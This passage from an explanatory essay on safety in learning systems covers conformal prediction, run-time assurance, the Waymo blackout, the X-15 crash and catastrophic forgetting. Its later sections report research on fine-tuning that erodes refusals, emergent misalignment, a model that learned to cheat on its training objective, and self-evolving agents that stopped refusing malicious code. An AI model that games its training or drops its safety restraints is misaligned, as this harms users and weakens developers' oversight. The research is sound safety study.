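Here *a* is the share of misses the operator will accept, and *a*(*t*) is the allowance used for forecast *t*. err(*t*) is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and *g* sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers the allowance, which widens the next interval, while a hit raises it slightly and narrows the next interval.

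If *a* = 0.1, *g* = 0.01 and the allowance starts at 0.1, each miss changes the allowance by 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.009. If an event begins and every forecast misses, the allowance is 0.001 after eleven misses and −0.008 after twelve. An allowance below zero means the interval must cover every possible value, so the thirteenth forecast cannot miss. With hourly forecasts, the company would have been wrong for the first twelve hours of the emergency. In practice, the intervals widen at every step and may start to include the true values sooner.

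A larger *g* shortens the delay. With *g* = 0.1, two misses are enough, but a single ordinary miss cuts the allowance from 10% to 1%, so the intervals fluctuate even when nothing unusual is happening.

Gibbs and Candès guarantee the average over a long run, whatever the data do. Adding up all the adjustments shows why. The total change in the allowance equals *g* times the gap between the expected and actual number of misses, and the allowance can never stray far outside the range from 0 to 1. After *T* forecasts, the share of misses must therefore lie within

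(max(*a*(1), 1 − *a*(1)) + *g*) / (*g* × *T*)

of the target. With the numbers above, this is 91/*T*. After 100 forecasts it allows a gap of 91 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. It takes 9,100 forecasts to bring the gap down to one point.

A system can even meet the target exactly and still be useless. Suppose the event continues and only an interval covering every possible value can contain the true one. From −0.008, each hit raises the allowance by 0.001, so it rises above zero after nine hits. The next forecast misses, which returns the allowance to −0.008. Nine forecasts in ten are therefore uninformative and the tenth is wrong, giving a miss rate of 10%. The method also needs the true value soon after each forecast. A power company knows the demand within the hour, but a hospital may wait days to learn whether an alert was correct.

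### Handing control to something simpler

Engineers who control machines often check whether a simpler controller could still rescue the machine, rather than whether an input is familiar. Lui Sha described this design, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the machine leaves the region from which the simple one can recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had advanced control laws and a simpler backup based on those of the older 747.

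For a car approaching an obstacle, the edge of that region is the stopping distance. At speed *v*, with a delay *d* before the brakes act and a deceleration *b*, the car needs

*v* × *d* + *v*² / (2*b*)

metres to stop. At 11 metres per second (about 25 miles an hour), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is about 18 metres. A learned controller can do anything it likes as long as the monitor starts braking before the gap gets that small. Nobody has to prove anything about the learned controller, so its developer can keep retraining it without redoing the proof. The monitor and the brakes have to stay as they were, and the learning software must have no way to change them.

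Aviation has a technical standard for this idea, F3269, which ASTM International published for drones in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to use monitors and recovery functions to limit an aircraft function that is too complex to verify, an approach known as run-time assurance. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind to keep it from flying into the ground. The system predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a map of the terrain, and, if the pilot has not reacted in time, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

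Run-time assurance works only if a safe state exists and the fallback can reach it in time from wherever the monitor hands over. An aeroplane in flight can't stop as a car can. The monitor also needs correct measurements and a correct model of how the machine behaves. In the example, if ice or oil halves the braking, the car needs about 30 metres to stop, so a monitor set to 18 metres acts too late. An unforeseen event like this can invalidate the proof even if the software works as designed.

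The design is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent of a stopping distance for medical advice or a long conversation. In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a "reset-and-recover" mechanism for AI systems that face dangers beyond their safeguards. The system would halt, redraw its safety limits and build a newly verified version from the parts it can still trust. This might deal with harmful drift, but somebody has to notice the danger first, and an earlier version may know even less about a new event than the current one. Halting also causes problems if people depend on the service.

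### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the power company PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, a junction where every driver stops and they take turns to go. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

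At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual level, and the remote workers took longer to answer. Because a car waits until it gets an answer, some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told cars to park or return to their depots.

The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county's transport authority, SFCTA, both report this as more than 1,500 cars, but the figure is for stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. The count also includes stops in ordinary congestion, not only those at dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Most of the cars had not broken down and could drive once the way was clear or someone had answered.

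*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), submitted on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case holding up a vehicle for 41 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after first calling the company about it.

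Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, though most of these were unrelated to driverless cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie passed on the locations of blocked streets himself, in five text messages over three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

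SFMTA admits that it cannot fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout, and that its staff were too busy to record everything. But its records cast doubt on Waymo's claim that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it. Reports of stalled cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, because the suspension did not immediately get the cars off the streets.

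### When everyone needs help at once

Experts on self-driving cars first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo said that its remote staff had too many requests, which fits the 96% of stops that ended with the car driving on. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

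A help desk can fail in the same way as the small repair crew faced with 10,000 breakdowns in one day. If 20 people support 800 cars and a blackout makes half of the cars request help at once, each worker has 20 requests to answer. At 30 seconds per request, the last car waits ten minutes. Meanwhile, the stationary cars block others, some of which then need help too.

Waymo's real staffing figures are less clear. KQED reported that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Its product director said it could provide more help as demand rose, but the company would not say how many staff it had added for emergencies.

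The blackout overwhelmed the remote workers who helped the cars, then the hotline that dispatchers relied on, and then the people who came to move stranded cars. KQED reports 62 retrievals by the company's roadside crews or tow trucks and two by emergency workers, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers had moved cars. Stopping is safe for one car on a quiet street, but when hundreds of cars may stop in the same part of a city, it is safe only if the roads stay open and help can get through.

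The blackout itself is hard to call unforeseen. "This is not an edge case," the former federal safety adviser Missy Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), since California often loses power. The hotline had also failed before. In June 2025, dispatchers called it five times in one afternoon and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text. The company had planned for dark traffic signals, but apparently not for the number of requests a fleet this size would make when a third of the city lost power.

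Waymo has since made changes that address this more directly. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces their requests for confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert, so that staff can respond sooner. The alert is a sensible kind of novelty detector, because hundreds of simultaneous requests are unusual even if each one looks ordinary. Marking a region is risky, however, because it removes some human checks during an emergency, and wrong information could mislead every car in the region at once.

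In March 2026 the company also told the city's supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it would not commit to directly feeding its software the fire department's warnings to avoid an area.

A different kind of event caused similar problems on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. City officials and transport campaigners told CBS News (*San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*) that several driverless cars had stalled in traffic lanes and some had reportedly run out of battery. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. This event involved no blackout that could be marked on a map, and the fallback again depended on roads that the stalled cars were helping to block.

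Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power and mobile connections and block roads at the same time. San Francisco's agencies want companies to prepare emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to rehearse them with the city, including on real roads. To test the fallback properly, a rehearsal would have to stop many cars together and remove some of the help they normally rely on.

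## Adaptive flight control: what a proof of stability leaves out

Aircraft controllers that retune themselves in flight have the longest record of any learning system used where mistakes can kill people. They adjust a few numbers instead of billions of weights, so engineers can often prove how they will behave. Their safety depends on the learning rule itself and on whether the real aircraft matches the assumptions in the proof, whereas run-time assurance relies on a fixed monitor and a fallback.

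An adaptive flight controller usually adjusts a gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Control surfaces such as the rudder work by deflecting air, so they have less effect in thin air and the controller needs a higher gain. In a conventional design, engineers choose the gains in advance, sometimes with a table for different speeds and altitudes. An adaptive controller finds its gain from how the aircraft responds. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), US Air Force studies had established by 1956 that this was possible in theory.

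### A controller that tunes one number

Let *x* be the angle by which an aircraft's nose has strayed from the right direction, and *u* the controller's correction:

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*

If *a* is positive, a small deviation grows by itself. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is the gain, so d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x* and the deviation shrinks whenever *k* is larger than *a*. The designer doesn't know *a*, so the controller raises the gain for as long as there is a deviation:

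d*k*/d*t* = *gx*²

The constant *g* sets how fast it learns. To prove that this works, engineers use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They look for a quantity that behaves like energy in a machine with friction, in that it is never negative and never rises. Pick any number *K* larger than *a* and define

*V* = *x*²/2 + (*k* − *K*)²/(2*g*)

Its rate of change is

d*V*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x*² + (*k* − *K*)*x*² = −(*K* − *a*)*x*²

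The changing gain *k* cancels out, and the remainder is never positive. *V* therefore cannot rise, so neither *x* nor *k* can grow without limit. Because *V* started at a finite value and falls at the rate (*K* − *a*)*x*², the total of *x*² over all time is finite. Since *x* cannot jump, it must approach zero. The controller does not need the values of *a* or *K*, because *K* appears only in the proof.

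### A disturbance that never stops

The proof assumes that nothing else pushes on the aircraft. Suppose a steady crosswind or a slightly bent surface adds a constant *d*, so that d*x*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*. The deviation now settles near *d*/(*k* − *a*), which is small when the gain is high but never zero. The gain therefore never stops rising. Putting this deviation into the learning rule gives d*k*/d*t* ≈ *gd*²/(*k* − *a*)², and so

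*k* − *a* ≈ (3*gd*²*t*)^(1/3)

In the equations, a gain that grows for ever does no harm. Real actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, take time to respond. Suppose the correction passes through two stages that each lag by 0.05 seconds, and let *a* = 1. At a fixed gain, the behaviour of the whole loop depends on the solutions of

0.0025*s*³ + 0.0975*s*² + 0.9*s* + (*k* − 1) = 0

A standard test says that the loop is stable only if 0.0975 × 0.9 is larger than 0.0025 × (*k* − 1), which means *k* has to stay below about 36. Above that, corrections arrive so late that they add to the swing they should oppose, and the nose oscillates about three times a second with growing force. With *g* = 10 and *d* = 1, the gain takes about 24 minutes to get there:

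| Time | Gain *k* | Deviation *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 13 | 0.082 |
| 3 minutes | 19 | 0.057 |
| 10 minutes | 27 | 0.038 |
| 24 minutes | 36 | 0.028 |

The deviation keeps falling until the controller fails, so anyone judging the controller by its error would think it was improving. The oscillation then makes *x*² larger, which raises the gain even faster. An engineer could have seen the danger by measuring how much more gain the loop could take before becoming unstable. After ten minutes, an increase of a third would have been enough.

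In 1985, Charles Rohrs and three colleagues published the best-known example of this kind of failure in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They simulated adaptive controllers with stability proofs controlling a machine that had a fast component the designs had ignored. In one run, the controller had to hold the output at 2 while a ripple of size 0.5, at about 2.6 cycles a second, disturbed the measurement. The output settled near 2, wobbled slightly for a while, and then diverged.

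At that frequency the machine's response lags by half a cycle, so feedback reinforces the ripple once the gain is high enough. The constant target also gave the controller too little information to tune its two numbers. Many pairs of values would hold the output at 2, so the ripple could push both numbers a long way with little visible effect. The frequency was an unfavourable choice, and a more varied target would have constrained the two numbers better. But a designer unaware of the ignored component can't tell which frequencies to avoid.

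### Ways to stop the drift

Control engineers have several remedies, but each gives up part of what the original proof guaranteed. A dead zone switches off learning when the deviation is small. If the controller in the example stops learning from deviations below 0.1, its gain stops rising at 11 after about half a minute. The deviation then stays at 0.1 for as long as the disturbance lasts, which is more than three times the unprotected controller's deviation just before it failed. The designer also has to know how large a disturbance can get. If *d* is above about 3.5, the deviation stays outside the dead zone until the gain has passed 36.

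Leakage makes the gain decay slowly unless errors keep it up, for instance with d*k*/d*t* = *gx*² − 0.1*k*. The gain now levels off at about 5.3 and the deviation at 0.23. If the disturbance stops, as in calm air, the gain falls below 1 within about 17 seconds and the aircraft is unstable again. Any small nudge then grows until the controller has raised the gain again. Even if the disturbance never returns, the deviation settles at 0.1 instead of zero.

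A designer can also limit the gain to a fixed maximum, say 20. The learning rule works as before below that limit, but the limit has to be right for conditions that nobody has seen. If damage raises *a* above 20, the limit keeps the gain too low to save the aircraft. If worn actuators double the lag to 0.1 seconds, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 16, so a limit of 20 no longer protects it.

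With any of these remedies, a proof can usually show only that the deviation stays within some range. The remedies also require advance knowledge of the disturbances, lags or possible damage, and adaptation was appealing because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, reaching 6.7 times the speed of sound and altitudes above 350,000 feet. A B-52 bomber carried it to 45,000 feet and released it. The third of the three aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

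Unlike the controller in the example, the MH-96 could lower its gain as well as raise it. It increased the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, close to instability. A filter picked out movement near the frequency of this oscillation, and a device called the gain changer compared the size of that movement with a fixed reference. The gain changer lowered the gain if the movement was larger than the reference and raised it if the movement was smaller, between fixed upper and lower limits.

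This worked well for most of the programme. In 65 flights, NASA counted only two lasting failures that affected the system's performance. One X-15 pilot judged the aircraft "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain versions, both above the atmosphere and during re-entry. In a simulator, the MH-96 gave acceptable handling even after engineers had changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it unaided. But the controller could mask faults. Eight other electronic components failed during the programme, and only maintenance technicians noticed, partly because the controller could raise its gain to make up for a lost channel.

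The weak point was that the gain changer could detect excessive gain only from the tremble. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), explain how other signals could cause it to set the gain wrongly. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contain some of the same frequency as the tremble, so they could lower the gain when nothing was wrong. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the tremble, so the gain kept rising. On two flights before the accident, this left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

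Calm flight could also cause trouble, because slack in the mechanical linkages absorbed small movements. This left no tremble to detect, so the gain drifted too high, and the controls shook briefly when a movement did get through. Engineers found this on a ground simulator and largely cured it, partly by making the gain fall faster once the shaking began.

### The last flight of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on a planned climb to 250,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod began to arc. The resulting electrical noise lasted nearly three minutes.

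The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would hardly have mattered in the lower atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But above the atmosphere the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters, which the MH-96 armed when its average gain rose above 90% and disarmed when that gain fell below 60%. According to Thompson and Welsh, the automatic thrusters were therefore off for almost the whole flight above the atmosphere, and Adams had no cockpit indication of this.

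Adams eventually switched to manual thrusters. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have read it as if it were in the usual one when it was in the other. His corrections turned the nose further from the direction of flight until the aircraft was travelling sideways. It entered a spin at well over 200,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound.

Adams came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. By then his large control movements and the rapid rotation had masked the tremble, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the gains should have come down, but a new oscillation in the control loop prevented this. The horizontal tail surfaces swung back and forth through 20 degrees as fast as their actuators could move them. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so he lost effective control of both.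 The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams was killed.

The MH-96 already had a maximum gain, but this limit did not help, because a maximum high enough for the edge of space was far too high for the air at 100,000 feet.

### How much the adaptation was to blame

The official inquiry attributed much of the crash to the pilot. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the investigators found that technical problems had added greatly to Adams's workload, but that vertigo had also contributed. They recommended medical screening for vertigo and a heading display in the control room, where nobody had been able to see the nose drifting.

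Barshi and colleagues describe the vertigo as speculation. They found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the planned experiments, although this doesn't rule it out later. They put more blame on managers, who had not required environmental tests of the probe, and on the ground controllers. The controllers had seen erratic data and knew about two warning lights and a temporary loss of damping, but told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft could very likely have been saved if the controllers had aborted the mission.

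Early on, the adaptive controller turned electrical noise into a loss of steering above the atmosphere. At the end, it produced an oscillation that broke up the aircraft after it had come out of its spin. Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as the procedure required, but the evidence suggests that he forgot.

A little over two years after the crash, Thompson and Welsh fairly put part of the blame on adaptation. They argued that separate surfaces for pitch and roll or faster actuators would have prevented the final oscillation, but that an adaptive system was supposed to cope with such practical compromises. The MH-96 had worked as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of events. The 64 earlier flights, all without a loss, were too few to show that the system was safe. By the same reasoning that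 RAND applied to driverless cars, they cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk of loss as high as one in 22 per flight.

They also doubted that most aircraft needed adaptation. The fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily at more than six times the speed of sound, and a designer could add a few preset gains if one was not enough.

### The redesign in simulation

Forty years later, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked what would have happened with a modern controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (2008). They simulated the aircraft with the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive.

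Their own controller starts from a conventional design with ten sets of preset gains along the planned flight path, and adds an adaptive correction. It uses the known limits of the actuators to work out how much of the error comes from a control surface that can't move any further, and learns only from the rest. A bound pulls the adjustable numbers back if they grow too large. With the same failure, the controller completed the flight about as well as it did with no failure, although the actuators were at or near their limits for long periods.

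Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. Their simulation doesn't support that claim. It modelled one tail surface losing most of its effect, which is the kind of failure the redesign was built to withstand. Thompson and Welsh's record of Adams's flight instead shows electrical noise lowering the gains and disarming the thrusters. The simulation also had no pilot misreading a display, and its version of the MH-96 never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did. The simulation is still useful because it shows that modern methods can handle a severe loss of control that the older design cannot.

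Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the accident two years later in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). In the abstract, they write more cautiously that the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash. The newer proof covers actuator limits, which the designers of the MH-96 had handled without a proof of stability. It still doesn't cover a faulty instrument or a thruster that switches off without warning.

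### Simulated damage on an F-15

NASA continued to work on adaptive control after the X-15. Its article *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the design for its Space Launch System rocket includes an adaptive controller that borrows from the MH-96. In the 2000s, NASA also flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that kept learning in flight. NASA hoped the network could help a pilot control an aircraft after damage that no designer had planned for.

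John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights in which software simulated a jammed tail surface. With one side of the tail stuck, a command to raise the nose also rolls the aircraft. Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, a task that requires constant small corrections, with and without the neural network's help. The network's learning generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll it led to a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make each swing larger.

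These flights used a real aircraft and real pilots, so they are better evidence about handling than the X-15 simulation, though the damage was imitated and the tests covered few situations. Pilots also adapt to a damaged aircraft. When the controller changes at the same time, the pilot has to keep relearning how the aircraft responds, and a proof about the controller and the airframe does not cover the pilot's adaptation.

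## How new learning erases old abilities and safety training

A large neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, unlike an adaptive flight controller, which has a few gains with known functions. Training the network on something new can therefore damage an unrelated ability or restraint. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen without an attacker or faulty data.

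### Why a training step forgets

Each training step lowers the error on the current examples. No part of the step measures the error on older examples, so nothing stops it from rising. A model with a single weight *w* is enough to show this. Let its error on the old task be *w*² and its error on the new task (*w* − 1)². After training on the old task, *w* is 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step of training on the new task replaces *w* with

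*w* − 0.2 × (*w* − 1)

The first step takes *w* to 0.2, which cuts the new error from 1 to 0.64 and raises the old one only from 0 to 0.04. After ten steps, *w* is 0.89 and the new error is almost gone, but the old error has risen to 0.80. Once *w* passes 0.5, each further small step adds more to the old error than it removes from the new one.

A developer can add a penalty, *L* × *w*², for moving away from the old value. The total is then lowest at

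*w* = 1/(1 + *L*)

If *L* is 1, both errors are 0.25. If *L* is 9, the old error falls to 0.01 but the new one rises to 0.81. No value of *L* makes both small, because the two tasks need different values of the one weight they share.

Real networks have more weights than they need, but ordinary training can erase an old ability even when a solution for both tasks exists. If we add a second weight *v* that affects only the new task, and the new error becomes (*w* + *v* − 1)², then setting *w* to 0 and *v* to 1 would solve both tasks. But the gradient is the same for both weights, so training on the new task from zero raises them equally until each is 0.5. The new error is then zero and the old error is 0.25.

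A model that keeps learning is especially likely to lose its ability to handle rare situations. A bank's fraud filter sees ordinary purchases every day, so training keeps correcting any errors it develops on them. But it may see no purchases from a flooded town for years, and its ability to recognise them can fade without affecting its average accuracy.

### Protecting what a model has learned

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies the penalty selectively. It estimates how strongly the model's old answers depend on each weight and makes the important weights harder to move:

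total loss = new loss + sum over weights of (*λ*/2) × *F* × (new value − old value)²

*F* is the estimated importance of a weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the whole penalty. In the two-weight example, *F* is zero for *v*, so training leaves *w* unchanged and moves *v* to 1. The estimate comes from a sample of old examples, so a weight that matters only in a situation missing from the sample gets a low *F*, and training can change it freely. EWC also treats each weight separately, so it can miss changes that are harmless individually but damaging in combination.

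Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so each training step also responds to errors on the old task. A version called dark experience replay also stores the model's original scores for each possible next word and penalises the model for departing from them. Developers can use replay only if they are allowed to keep the old data, and it directly protects only what the stored examples cover.

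A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, called an adapter. In the common LoRA design, a layer that used to compute *Wx* now computes *Wx* + *BAx*, where *A* and *B* are much smaller than *W*. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, *W* has about 16.8 million weights and a typical adapter about 65,000. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but while it is attached it can change any behaviour, including a refusal. Using separate adapters for separate tasks avoids some interference, but choosing the right one is difficult in an unfamiliar situation.

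Chan argues in her 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that forgetting has become less of a problem because large models have more capacity and their tasks interfere less with each other. But she counts adapters among the incomplete solutions, since they work for a single step of learning and don't build up knowledge over many steps. The SEAL model had this difficulty, gradually losing accuracy on earlier passages as it studied new ones.

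### Refusals depend on the same weights

Developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests by training it further after it has learned to write. The refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) could weaken these refusals, even when the examples were harmless and widely used.

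Several explanations have appeared since. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small fraction of the weights. If an answer opens with an apology, a refusal usually follows, so a small shift in the odds of the opening words can change the whole reply. Models also tend to slip back towards what they learned in their original training, which used far more data. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites evidence that this tendency is stronger in larger models, so Chan's reassurance about large models may not extend to their safety training. Chan gives the example of a researcher who turned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web text.

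Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested whether remedies for forgetting also keep a model refusing harmful requests. They gave LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, safety training on 10,000 examples. Then they fine-tuned it on harmless maths, film-review or coding data and measured how many harmful requests it answered, averaged over three standard sets of such requests.

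| Method | Harmful requests answered after maths training | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests answered after coding training | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

All of these runs used LoRA adapters, so the model lost most of its refusals without any change to its original weights. The damage also depended on the task. After ordinary training on film reviews, the model answered only 6.2% of harmful requests. EWC left most of the harm from maths training in place and kept the model from learning code. Replay worked much better and needed only one safety example for every 20 new ones.

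Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests that merely looked risky. When a tenth of the user's data was harmful, the model trained on maths refused 14.4% of such requests with replay, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Another method, which stored no safety examples and kept the model's internal representations close to the old ones, led to only 3.0% of such requests being refused. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, the model trained with this method answered 55.6% of harmful requests, compared with 3.5% with replay.

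These were small models, and each went through one round of new training, whereas a system that learns in use goes through many. *SafeAnchor* points out that existing defences address a single round of adaptation, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of restraints as a structural property of fine-tuning that is present even with harmless data. If each update removed 1% of the remaining refusals, each version would look almost as safe as the last, but only 37% of the refusals would be left after 100 updates, or about three weeks at one update every five hours.

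### Narrow training with broad effects

New training can also add behaviour that nobody intended. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began mentioning goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational personality. A more serious case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports malicious answers at rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the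 effect largely disappeared. The model had therefore generalised from something about the intent behind the answers more than from the code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is not only a matter of models forgetting to refuse. It also appeared when the team trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to copy.

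Their explanation is that a model first learns from text containing many kinds of characters, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Strengthening one such character reduces the training error efficiently because it makes all 6,000 bad answers more likely at once. But the same character also behaves badly outside the training subject. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

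Later experiments on open models support this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened such patterns in four models, producing misalignment rates of up to 62%, and traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a set of persona patterns throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

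The effect has also appeared in many other settings. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after bad medical training, 34.5% after bad financial training and 27.3% after bad sports training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. These rates are not comparable because the questions and graders differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares eight models and thirteen datasets, argues that models with the same rate on a single test can still have quite different problems. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules and found none that clearly reduced misalignment without teaching the narrow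 task less well.

It is unclear how much of this would happen to a system that learns from honest use, because the researchers deliberately used bad training data. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. At 5%, the toxic pattern was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Cheating in training may be a more realistic route to misalignment. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model that learned to cheat on its training objective became misaligned in ways that ordinary behavioural tests barely revealed.

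Wang and colleagues also found that the damage was easy to undo. About 120 examples of correct code reduced the misalignment of the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They claim this only for emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment but found that both it and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Most of the apparent quick recovery vanished once they controlled for answer length.

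### Agents that improve themselves

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied systems closer to continual learning. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and a self-evolving agent also changes itself as it works. Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise this way without deliberate training on unsafe data.

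Some of the tested systems change their weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. All the tested versions, with 7 or 14 billion weights, became less safe. The researchers repeated the process for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion weights, and safety, measured every ten steps, declined gradually throughout. The problems the models invented contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

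An agent can also lose its restraints while its weights stay frozen. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, kept notes on strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before this, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent with notes neither refused nor did real harm. The experiment only compared the agent with and without notes, so part of the drop in refusals may come from placing pages of coding advice before the request, regardless of their content. Either way, deleting the notes would restore the original agent.

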